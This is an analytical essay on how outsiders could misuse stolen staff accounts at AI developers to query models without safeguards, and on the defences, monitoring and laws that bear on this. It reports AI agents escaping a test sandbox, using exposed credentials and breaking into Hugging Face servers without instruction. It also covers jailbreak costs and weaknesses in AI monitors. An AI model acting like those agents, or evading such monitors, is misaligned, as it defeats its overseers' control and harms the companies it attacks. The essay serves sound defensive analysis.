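A biological weapon takes months of laboratory work, but the outsider can use 72 hours of questions about a virus to plan that work and keep the plan afterwards. Anthropic has tested how much a model without safeguards helps with such planning over about the same period.

In the trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence tried to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The method was already in the scientific literature, and Anthropic chose the task because it needs the kind of specialised knowledge that working with dangerous viruses requires. Each person had 16 working hours within three days. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 critical points, and an error at any of these would make the procedure fail.

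Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. In five more runs, the helpful-only model worked as an agent with a wider set of tools.

The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group and 4.0 for the agent runs. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than the internet-only group's.

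Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and no group came close. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol is difficult for experts to carry out.

The groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 had four days instead of three and averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6.

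A bigger limitation of the trial as evidence about safeguards is that no group used Mythos Preview with its safeguards on, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over Opus 4.6 came from a more capable model and how much from missing safeguards. A group with the classifiers on might have done far worse, or it might have got most of the same help by asking questions that looked harmless. Adding a group of twelve with the safeguards on would have given a much better answer.

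Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts question the helpful-only version about how to cause mass casualties. The median expert gave it 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it would save a specialist meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. The experts said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session. But it tended to suggest overcomplicated methods and stated guesses as confidently as established facts.

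In a third test, ten biologists had up to 16 hours each with the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to work.

Three days with Mythos Preview would therefore have given Ines's intruder a better plan, but probably not a working one. The intruder would also have lost access to the model before the laboratory work began, when many practical questions come up. This is only moderately reassuring in December 2026, because the results are eight months old. Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on what a model can't do are the most likely to erode.

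### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hacking is different because an attacker can complete the attack while still using the model. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, its leading public model GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype, could find and exploit software flaws. To see the most they could do, it ran them without the hacking safeguards, standing instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

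On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in supporting software and escaped. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's production systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026).

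This was not access theft, because no outsider took over an OpenAI account and nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. The agents themselves found and used login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

In the incident, two models with reduced safeguards broke into a technology company's systems within days, with no person directing them, which is evidence of their capability. Someone in control of the same models could presumably have used them to attack a hospital.

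It also offers a rough comparison between a released and an unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The prototype carried out the main series of intrusions. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of its methods and copied a little private data, but failed to get broader access. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models may not have made the same number of attempts, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents could read what the other agents had shared.

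Ines's intruder might get less out of the models than the test did. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to join in the unauthorised activity. AISI has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A staff account with ordinary usage limits would therefore give an intruder less capable agents than those in the incident.

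On the other hand, an intruder might have much longer than 72 hours. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet. Alerts on 27 June and 5 July had already led staff to related activity by agents in the same kind of test, but after the first, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. If a company can take this long to recognise an attack from its own test environment, it could easily take three days to notice strange questions from a researcher's account.

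### What could the attacker use instead?

An outsider who could do the same harm without Ines's account gains little by stealing it, so the choice of baseline matters. Anthropic's biology tests measure uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Delaney and colleagues compare an internal model with what the public can use now. Their baseline is better for this question because an attacker in December 2026 can bypass a public model's safeguards or download a model.

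Tricking a public model can be very cheap. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts to find universal jailbreaks. It defined these as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding one at about $58 and $278 for the two weakest models.

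Those models were xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For hacking alone, $24 was enough to break Grok's safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. An expert can find many more jailbreaks, and by December 2025 AISI had found universal ones in every system it tested. The work was getting harder, though, and Davies reports that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so even strong safeguards may not stay hard to beat.

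Models still differed in November on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. But one success may yield only one harmful answer, and dozens of questions about chemical weapons could get the account banned.

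An attacker who is satisfied with Grok 4.5 can therefore get something close to a safeguard-free version of it for less than $100. Stealing a staff account for that purpose would be a waste of effort. The account is more useful to someone who needs the abilities of a better-defended model, or who needs many answers in a row without setting off an alarm.

Open-weight models are the other main alternative. For an attacker, they amount to released models with their safeguards off, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can run and retrain them as freely as a weight thief could. Davies found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems even before any retraining.

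*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

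Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Open-weight models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, which would make open-weight models look better than they are.

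Raschka's dates suggest that someone who broke into Mythos 5 in early June would have been at most about five months ahead of people using open-weight models. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, reached its score of 323 in early June. By 4 November at the latest, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, anyone could download a model with a higher score. But these scores come from a general index, and Mythos 5 may have been further ahead in hacking.

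An unreleased model adds to the head start for as long as the developer withholds it. Mythos Preview was withheld for at least six weeks, and Anthropic may withhold Model 2 indefinitely. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

A five-month wait for open-weight models to catch up matters more for hacking than for biology. Whoever gets a strong hacking model first can use it before defenders have fixed the same flaws. Someone who plans to spend years on a biological weapon can wait for an open-weight model. The delay is still useful if governments and laboratories spend the time improving their defences.

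Open-weight models are already good enough for many criminals to do plenty of damage to ordinary targets. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. But AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, found in July that Kimi K3, then a new open-weight release, trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. A stolen account would matter most against well-defended targets, where this difference could decide whether an attack works.

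Most thieves therefore have alternatives that are nearly as good. The exceptions are people who need the hacking ability of the newest models, or reliable help on subjects that the best-defended models block. These people are probably few, but they could do the most harm.

### Would leaving the safeguards on have helped?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its products' systems for detecting dangerous hacking would have flagged the high-risk outputs from the test. Automatic review, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions OpenAI examined. Using the software and standing instructions from its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100.

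The hundredfold fall is in how often models attack without being asked, so it has little relevance to access theft. A thief would ask for the attack and might be able to change the model's instructions. Automatic review would also help less if it only asked the user to confirm, because the thief could simply confirm. Classifiers are more relevant because they can block a harmful request whoever sends it.

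A thief who tried to jailbreak a safeguarded internal model would have to succeed within 72 hours, and every failed attempt could alert the developer. Neither problem would arise if the model had no classifiers.

Some exemptions from safeguards are worth the risk. Anthropic could not have learned much from a virology trial in which the model refused to answer, and OpenAI needed to know what its models could do without safeguards. Applying safeguards to every employee would rule out these measurements. The case against exemptions is much stronger when nobody needs them for their work, as with the accidental one for Anthropic's contractors.

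Leaving the safeguards on would achieve little against an intruder with enough privilege to disable them, but only some accounts have that privilege. Developers don't publish who can change these settings, so the table is based on what each kind of access would normally allow.

| Stolen account | Could the thief remove the safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staff chat account | No |
| Contractor or vetted partner | No |
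| Outside evaluator | No, but the developer may already have switched some off |
| Researcher with fine-tuning rights | Trained refusals, yes; classifiers, only if the altered model can run without them |
| Someone who grants exemptions or runs the classifiers | Yes |
| Someone who can copy or load the weights | Yes, by running a separate copy |

The objection holds for the last two kinds of account and often for researchers who can fine-tune, since much research already runs without classifiers. It fails for ordinary staff, contractors and partners, whose accounts outsiders are most likely to get because there are so many.

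Even an intruder with privileged access has to take an extra step to remove a safeguard. They need to know which setting to change, and the change may leave a record or need another employee's approval. If the stolen account is already exempt from the safeguard, the intruder can skip this step.

Privileges can also grow during an intrusion. In July, OpenAI's agents started with the restricted access of a test environment and eventually gained administrator rights over part of the company's research infrastructure. An outsider could use an unrestricted model in the same way to get from Ines's account to one that controls the classifiers. The objection would then apply to more accounts than the table suggests, but only if the first model the outsider reached could carry out the attack and had no safeguard that stopped it.

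## Which defences would limit the damage?

Classifiers that stay on for staff help only after someone has taken over an account. Ines, the researcher in the earlier examples, used a hardware key but still lost control of her account, because the outsider copied her session token after she logged in.

### What a hardware key stops

A hardware key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. It holds a different secret for each site, and the browser lets it use only the one that matches the site's address. A fake login page has the wrong address, so the key gives it nothing an attacker could use. A six-digit code from a phone isn't tied to an address, so if an employee types one into a fake page, the attacker can enter it on the real page a few seconds later.

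A phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 tested both kinds of login. Its targets included Twilio, which handles calls and text messages for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. Employees received texts about expired passwords or changed schedules, with links to copies of their company's login page. Some employees at both companies entered their passwords.

At Twilio, the attackers used the stolen logins to enter internal systems and reached data belonging to 209 customers, by the company's final count. Cloudflare reported that at least 76 of its employees received the texts within a minute and that three entered their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords but could not log in, because Cloudflare required a hardware key for all its applications.

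Real attacks rarely allow such a close comparison, with almost the same bait and the same mistake by staff at both companies. But there were only two companies, and Cloudflare also blocked the fake site and reset the three employees' logins. Google's experience also suggests that hardware keys help. In 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017.

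Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists hardware keys among the company's controls, but these leave some routes open. A help desk that replaces lost keys after a phone call can give one to an impostor. Programs that log in with API keys don't use hardware keys, so an attacker who finds an API key in public code can still use it.

### Protecting the session after login

Hardware keys don't stop an intruder who can bypass the login page, as Cloudflare itself later found. In November 2023 an intruder got into its internal wiki and source code with one access token and three credentials meant for programs. Thieves had taken these in an earlier break-in at Okta, Cloudflare's login supplier, and Cloudflare had failed to replace them. Thieves now collect session tokens in bulk, as the infostealer data released in August 2026 showed.

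A developer can make stolen login tokens expire sooner, as Anthropic does with hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. A token copied at a random moment in a one-hour session works for another 30 minutes on average. That is much better than a token that lasts for days, but a thief could still collect about 135,000 words in half an hour at RAND's example rate of 100 text tokens per second. Short sessions protect better against someone who needs to experiment for days than against someone who arrives with a list of questions.

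A developer can also restrict where a token works. Anthropic allows only approved company devices to log in to systems that contain model weights. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources requested from outside approved network locations, to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. If the same rules had applied to Ines's chat page, the outsider's second machine would have received an error message.

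Google has built a related protection into its Chrome browser. Chrome stores a secret in the computer's security chip, and the website issues short-lived tokens. To get a new token, the browser has to prove that it has the secret, which never leaves the chip. A token copied to another computer therefore stops working within minutes.

None of this stops malware that sends requests from Ines's own laptop. Anthropic tries to block such malware by allowing only approved software on employees' devices. But a coding agent is approved software that runs commands for whoever instructs it, so a thief who controls the agent's session may not need malware.

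Anthropic describes these measures in an appendix on the security of model weights. It isn't public how far they also cover the pages and endpoints through which staff use models. The measures could cover these too at moderate cost, because companies already give their employees managed laptops.

The Hacktron researchers took over a public help forum at OpenAI and moved from there into employees' main accounts. An intruder cannot do this if the forum has its own logins. The same reasoning supports separating employees' accounts on public products from the accounts that reach private code. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and it has retired some services that different systems shared. These changes make it harder for an intruder who controls one service to use the others.

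The table compares three of these defences against the main ways of taking over an account.

| Way in | Hardware key | Managed devices only | One-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Stops it | Stops it | Little effect |
| Token copied to another computer | No effect | Stops it if the server checks every request | Cut it to an hour at most |
| Malware on the employee's computer | No effect once a session is open | No effect | Make the thief wait for each new login |
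| Help desk tricked into a reset | Stops it unless the desk also replaces keys | Stops it unless the desk also approves devices | No effect |
| Login lent by its owner | The owner can complete the login | The owner must lend the device too | The owner must help every hour |
| Flaw in the sign-in service | Little effect | Stops it only if a separate system checks the device | Little effect |

### Giving each account less

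A developer can also limit what a thief can reach after taking over an account. It can sort its models and exemptions into tiers, give most employees the safeguarded models, and have the rest request more access when they need it.

Access to helpful-only models should expire. Suppose 26 researchers each need such a model for two weeks a year. If they all have permanent access, a thief could reach the model through any of their 26 accounts at any time of year. If each researcher's access ends after two weeks and they take turns, only one account has access at any time, so a thief who steals one of the 26 at random has a 1 in 26 chance of reaching the model.

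Permanent permissions are also easy to forget. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman includes forgotten permissions among the old security gaps that AI models make easier to find. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It did not mention standing access to models without safeguards, the kind that matters most for access theft.

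A thief who controls Ines's account could request the helpful-only model in her name. Requiring a second person's approval, as Anthropic does for access to weights, makes this harder, especially if the approver calls Ines to ask why she needs the model.

Reviewers can start approving requests out of habit, though. Anthropic's coding agents ask employees to review unfamiliar commands before running them. In the February report, Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because employees almost never see a malicious one. A manager who approves twenty genuine requests a week may be just as inattentive when a malicious one arrives. Expiring grants make this worse by creating more requests, so approval probably works best for access that is both rarely needed and dangerous.

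Defences for the weights have the same limitation. In February, Anthropic's security programme did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An outsider who takes over such a person's account has the same access. A programme that meets its stated aim may therefore still fail to stop a thief who steals one of these insiders' credentials.

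A developer could put the endpoint for its helpful-only models on a closed network that only certain machines can reach. A copied token would then be useless without access to one of those machines. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow people's work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the accompanying physical security.

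Helpful-only models seem like good candidates to isolate first, because few people need them, and those people use them mostly for planned tests. Isolating a model that thousands of employees use for everyday coding would be far more disruptive.

### Contractors, vendors and partners

Many of these controls assume that the developer owns the employee's laptop and decides whom to hire, but with contractors it may do neither. The Next Web reports that vendors vetted Anthropic's roughly 50,000 exempt contractors, and that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled would-be weapon-makers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

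Hardware keys and managed devices would not stop someone who can get hired, because that person doesn't need to steal a login. Better screening would help, but it is hard to enforce across many vendors and tens of thousands of contractors. Limiting what the work platform lets contractors do is more dependable. Some rating work requires only a fixed set of answers, not the open-ended conversations that most of those contractors could have with the model. A thief who took over an account restricted to such work could read the answers but not send prompts to the model.

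Partners need open-ended access, often without some safeguards. Anthropic vets users by hand before exempting them from its biological classifiers. It considers whether the organisation is legitimate and complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects information. This vetting can keep out a careless partner, but it doesn't detect a later break-in.

In July 2026, Claude models got into real systems during outside tests. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should keep API keys outside the model's working environment so that the model cannot read or leak them. They should also state the targets and permitted actions before each exercise, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes beyond them.

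Anthropic designed these practices to contain its models, but the advance statement could also help expose a thief. A monitor is unlikely to spot one strange hacking request at a company that makes hacking requests all day, but it has a much better chance if the company has declared that this week's exercise involves three named test machines. In August, Anthropic was still writing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5.

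### Making stolen access less useful

Classifiers can block a thief's requests only where they are running, so safeguards should be on unless someone has a reason to remove them. In February, Anthropic ran its automatic screening for misuse, such as bioweapons development, on much but not all of its internal traffic. In August, it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A control that only prevents accidents might let a thief switch the protections off on purpose, so it would be safer to require permission to switch them off deliberately too.

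Caps on volume also help against some thieves. A limit of 200 exchanges a day would rule out serious distillation or resale through Ines's account, but it would not affect someone who asks 50 careful questions a day.

Anomaly detection compares what an account does now with what it usually does. A login from a new country is easy to spot, but a thief working through Ines's own laptop would not produce one. Other signs are activity at odd hours, a sudden interest in models she has never used, or questions about viruses when her job is writing training code.

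Anthropic's review shows how hard the last kind of sign is to interpret. After discovering the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic used a model to search for harmful biological content in every message people had sent over the eleven months. The Next Web reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to ask dangerous questions. The other 62, about 5% of those flagged, had no such explanation.

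Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But if a thief had taken over the account of someone in those exercises, the thief's transcripts would have been hidden among the legitimate ones. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, each flagged transcript had about an 8% chance of being read. Developers therefore have most reason to watch the accounts of people who ask dangerous questions as part of their job. Device and location checks matter more for these accounts, because a thief is hardest to detect there from content alone.

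### Monitors built for misbehaving models

Developers have put much more public effort into catching models that misbehave than into catching people who use someone else's account. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block an action. Reviewing records afterwards can reveal a theft and limit how long it lasts, but by then the thief has already received answers from the model.

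According to Anthropic's February report, a supervising model checked at least 10% of coding agents' code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In a test on 187 artificial attack scenarios, the supervising model caught 91%. Anthropic has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

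OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

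These monitors may be less effective against access theft. If a thief tells an agent to copy a code repository, the agent is following instructions, and its reasoning may show nothing unusual. The monitor would have to detect that the action itself is dangerous or that Ines would not have asked for it. A thief who only types questions into a chat page, without giving the model any tools, appears to fall outside OpenAI's requirement.

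Google DeepMind's public commitments have a similar focus. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger protection against weight theft as models become more capable. A September 2025 update extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Neither measure determines how employees log in or which models their accounts can use.

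METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. It included examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. METR published its review in October 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions before publication.

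The finding comes from an assessment of the risk from misaligned models, so it is only indirect evidence about intruders. Anthropic has separate security monitoring on its servers and employees' devices, designed mainly to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. That monitoring might detect malware on Ines's laptop. It is less likely to detect an ordinary-looking chat session with a valid token, where the best evidence may be the record of prompts sent to the model. Weaknesses in monitoring model use therefore also matter for access theft.

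An attacker with a stolen account may also learn what the monitors look for. All full-time Anthropic employees can see the company's full Frontier Safety Roadmap, which includes details of its current protections that the public version leaves out.

Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". Searching a single record could reveal that a strange login was followed ten minutes later by a strange question, a link that separate teams with separate logs might never notice.

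### Cutting the thief off

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, but The Next Web reports that the key had by then given access for about two weeks. Noticing the problem a day earlier would have shortened the access far more than halving the response time, which would have saved only 45 minutes.

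People can still waste an early warning by deciding slowly, as happened at OpenAI in May, when staff saw signs of its agents' activity but did not understand them. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It made this rule for misbehaving models, but it would work equally well for suspicious staff accounts. Suspending an account would stop a theft in progress, and Ines would lose part of an afternoon if the alert were mistaken.

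An effective suspension has to cover everything created or started through the account. Closing Ines's browser session does not cancel an API key the thief created during it, stop an agent that is still running or remove a model the thief has retrained.

### Should internal models come first?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should start with the internal models that pose more risk than their leading public model. It proposes that each company identify these models and give them stronger security by default, enough to withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hackers. Such models include helpful-only models and ones that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and they receive little outside scrutiny. Starting with them would also let a company test strict controls before applying those controls everywhere.

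The essay is mainly about stolen weights, but its proposal would work better against access theft. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, guarding the Mythos copy more closely would do little to prevent weight theft if a thief could take the Fable copy instead. A thief who wants access without safeguards has to reach an endpoint or account that offers it, and a developer can protect those separately.

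To do this, a company has to know which models it is running. The essay recommends an inventory of every internal variant, with an automatic process for deciding which need closer assessment, because some research variants may never go through the usual tests. Anthropic's February inventory was a public example, but it grouped models into categories and apparently counted internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 under the public model's name. To help against access theft, the inventory would also need to record who can send requests to each variant, from which devices, and when that access ends. It would then at least include any helpful-only endpoint that someone forgot to shut down.

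The main drawback is slower research. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays from its work since July, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), many of its teams put other work on hold. The essay warns that companies will keep putting off proposals that ignore such drawbacks, and recommends asking staff which restrictions they could work under. This also makes sense for security, because researchers who find the approved route to a model too slow may set up another that nobody monitors.

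## Do safety frameworks and laws cover this route?

A developer that finds the stricter controls too costly may ask whether any safety framework or law requires them. Suppose Ines's colleague Tomas, who needs only a password and a six-digit code to log in, types both into a fake login page. An outsider then uses his account for three days to question a helpful-only model, but copies no weights. The company discovers the intrusion on the fourth day and knows of no injury.

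The rules that might apply were mostly written for other events, such as the theft of model weights, the misuse of a public product or a model acting against its developer.

### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments. They promised to put resources into guarding "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against both hackers and insiders. Tomas's intruder never touched the weights, so that promise doesn't cover the intrusion. The companies also agreed to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including before deployment. Such an assessment could include stolen staff accounts, but the commitments leave that choice to the company.

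The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July comes closer to covering this route. It lists capability levels at which a model becomes more dangerous. For each level, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

The first level covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The recommendation for these models is that developers show that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Neither category covers this case, because a staff chat page is not a product surface and the intruder stole no weights.

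The wording is broader for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons. For these models, developers should make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe "via unauthorized access to or modification of models", with stolen weights given as one example. Tomas's intruder clearly had unauthorised access.

For models that could automate AI research, the recommendation extends to malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Developers would have to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", which describes a helpful-only endpoint well. A control that prevented Tomas from misusing the model would usually also stop an outsider using his account.

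The policy's best language on access theft is in the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow. Anthropic's own plans include one relevant item at the first level, "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". This promise covers who may use a model, not where its weights are, and it doesn't specify how trusted users must log in.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This covers an outsider with a stolen login, but only as a general aim. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework fits the case less well because it focuses on weight theft. The passage on internal deployment that Delaney and colleagues quote from it is about a model "undermining human control", whereas the model in Tomas's case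 does exactly what a human tells it to do.

**What Anthropic would have to disclose.** Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. These criteria don't include the danger a model would pose if an outsider gained access to it, so the report could omit a helpful-only version.

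Each report must also describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's protections differed from its earlier descriptions of them. If the previous report had claimed that every staff account used a hardware key, Tomas's account would be such a case. If the protections worked as described but the intruder still got past them, the policy doesn't clearly require the report to mention the intrusion.

The July version also changed which employees can read these reports unredacted. Anthropic used to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter limits as the company grows. The change should leave fewer accounts from which a thief could read about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

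### Does an outsider with an insider's login count as an insider?

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections against misuse and weight theft. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company narrowed the security part in May 2025. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

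The levels have mattered much less since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped defining fixed lists of controls for future levels. But Anthropic still uses ASL-3 to describe its present protections, which it promises to maintain or improve. The exclusion also remains. Anthropic writes in its February risk report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

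Tomas can query models but cannot reach the systems that hold their weights, so he is not a sophisticated insider in this sense. Anyone who takes over his account is therefore an ordinary outside attacker, and the exclusion does not apply.

It is less clear whether the policy covers an outsider who phishes an engineer who can request access to those systems. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop engineers with that access, and the policy does not settle whether to class an attacker by who they are or by what they can do. The login and device checks should still work against this outsider, who may not be able to pass them as the engineer can.

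Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also matters for access theft. The biological threat it had in mind involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than model theft to lead to such widespread access, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much risk.

A stolen login to an unguarded model is neither a jailbreak nor model theft. In Anthropic's defence, one stolen account serves one person or a small group, not many users. But in the same month it made this change, the company began accidentally exempting about 50,000 contractors from its biological classifiers, which gave them a less guarded model by a route the explanation doesn't mention.

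### What the American laws protect

California and New York have passed nearly identical laws on frontier AI. California enacted its law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the amendments to that state's law on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Until then, Tomas's employer would have no duties under the New York law.

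Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties relevant here fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Asking a model questions does not modify or transfer its weights. The word "unreleased" may narrow the duty further, because it is unclear whether a helpful-only version of a public model counts as unreleased.

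A second duty is more likely to apply to stolen credentials, since it requires the framework to cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of the company's models. A company could reasonably treat a stolen account as part of that risk, but it could also argue that internal use means use by its own staff, which would exclude an intruder's use.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Hacking counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An intruder who leaves an agent to attack a hospital network unsupervised might therefore meet this part of the definition, but one who directs each step of the attack would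 not.

Neither law sets a minimum standard of security, but a company has to comply with the framework it publishes. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If Tomas's employer had promised to require hardware keys for every account with access to a helpful-only model, that promise would be enforceable. But nothing requires the company to make the promise, and the threat of a fine is a reason not to make it.

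### When a break-in becomes a reportable incident

The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The part of the definition closest to Tomas's case covers "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. His case meets neither condition, so the company would not have to report it. For the same reasons, the company probably would not have had to report the Mythos Preview access under these provisions.

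If the event qualified, California would give the company 15 days from discovery to report it. New York would give it 72 hours after determining that an incident had happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had.

If the intruder's questions later helped someone poison ten people, the company would probably have no duty to report it under these definitions. Ten deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the intruder never had access to the weights, which both laws define as numerical parameters. The company would have to report if the intruder had stolen the weights and injured one person.

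It seems a stretch to call an outsider's takeover a "loss of control" of the model, which is reportable under SB 53 if it causes death or injury, because the developer can still shut the model down. A lawyer could argue otherwise, but the law's opening mentions loss of control in a passage about malicious uses and malfunctions, where the term reads more naturally as a malfunction.

Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require harm to have happened already, and the fourth is about models that deceive their developers. On a literal reading, a company that found plans for next week's attack in Tomas's chat history would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone, though it would presumably call the police.

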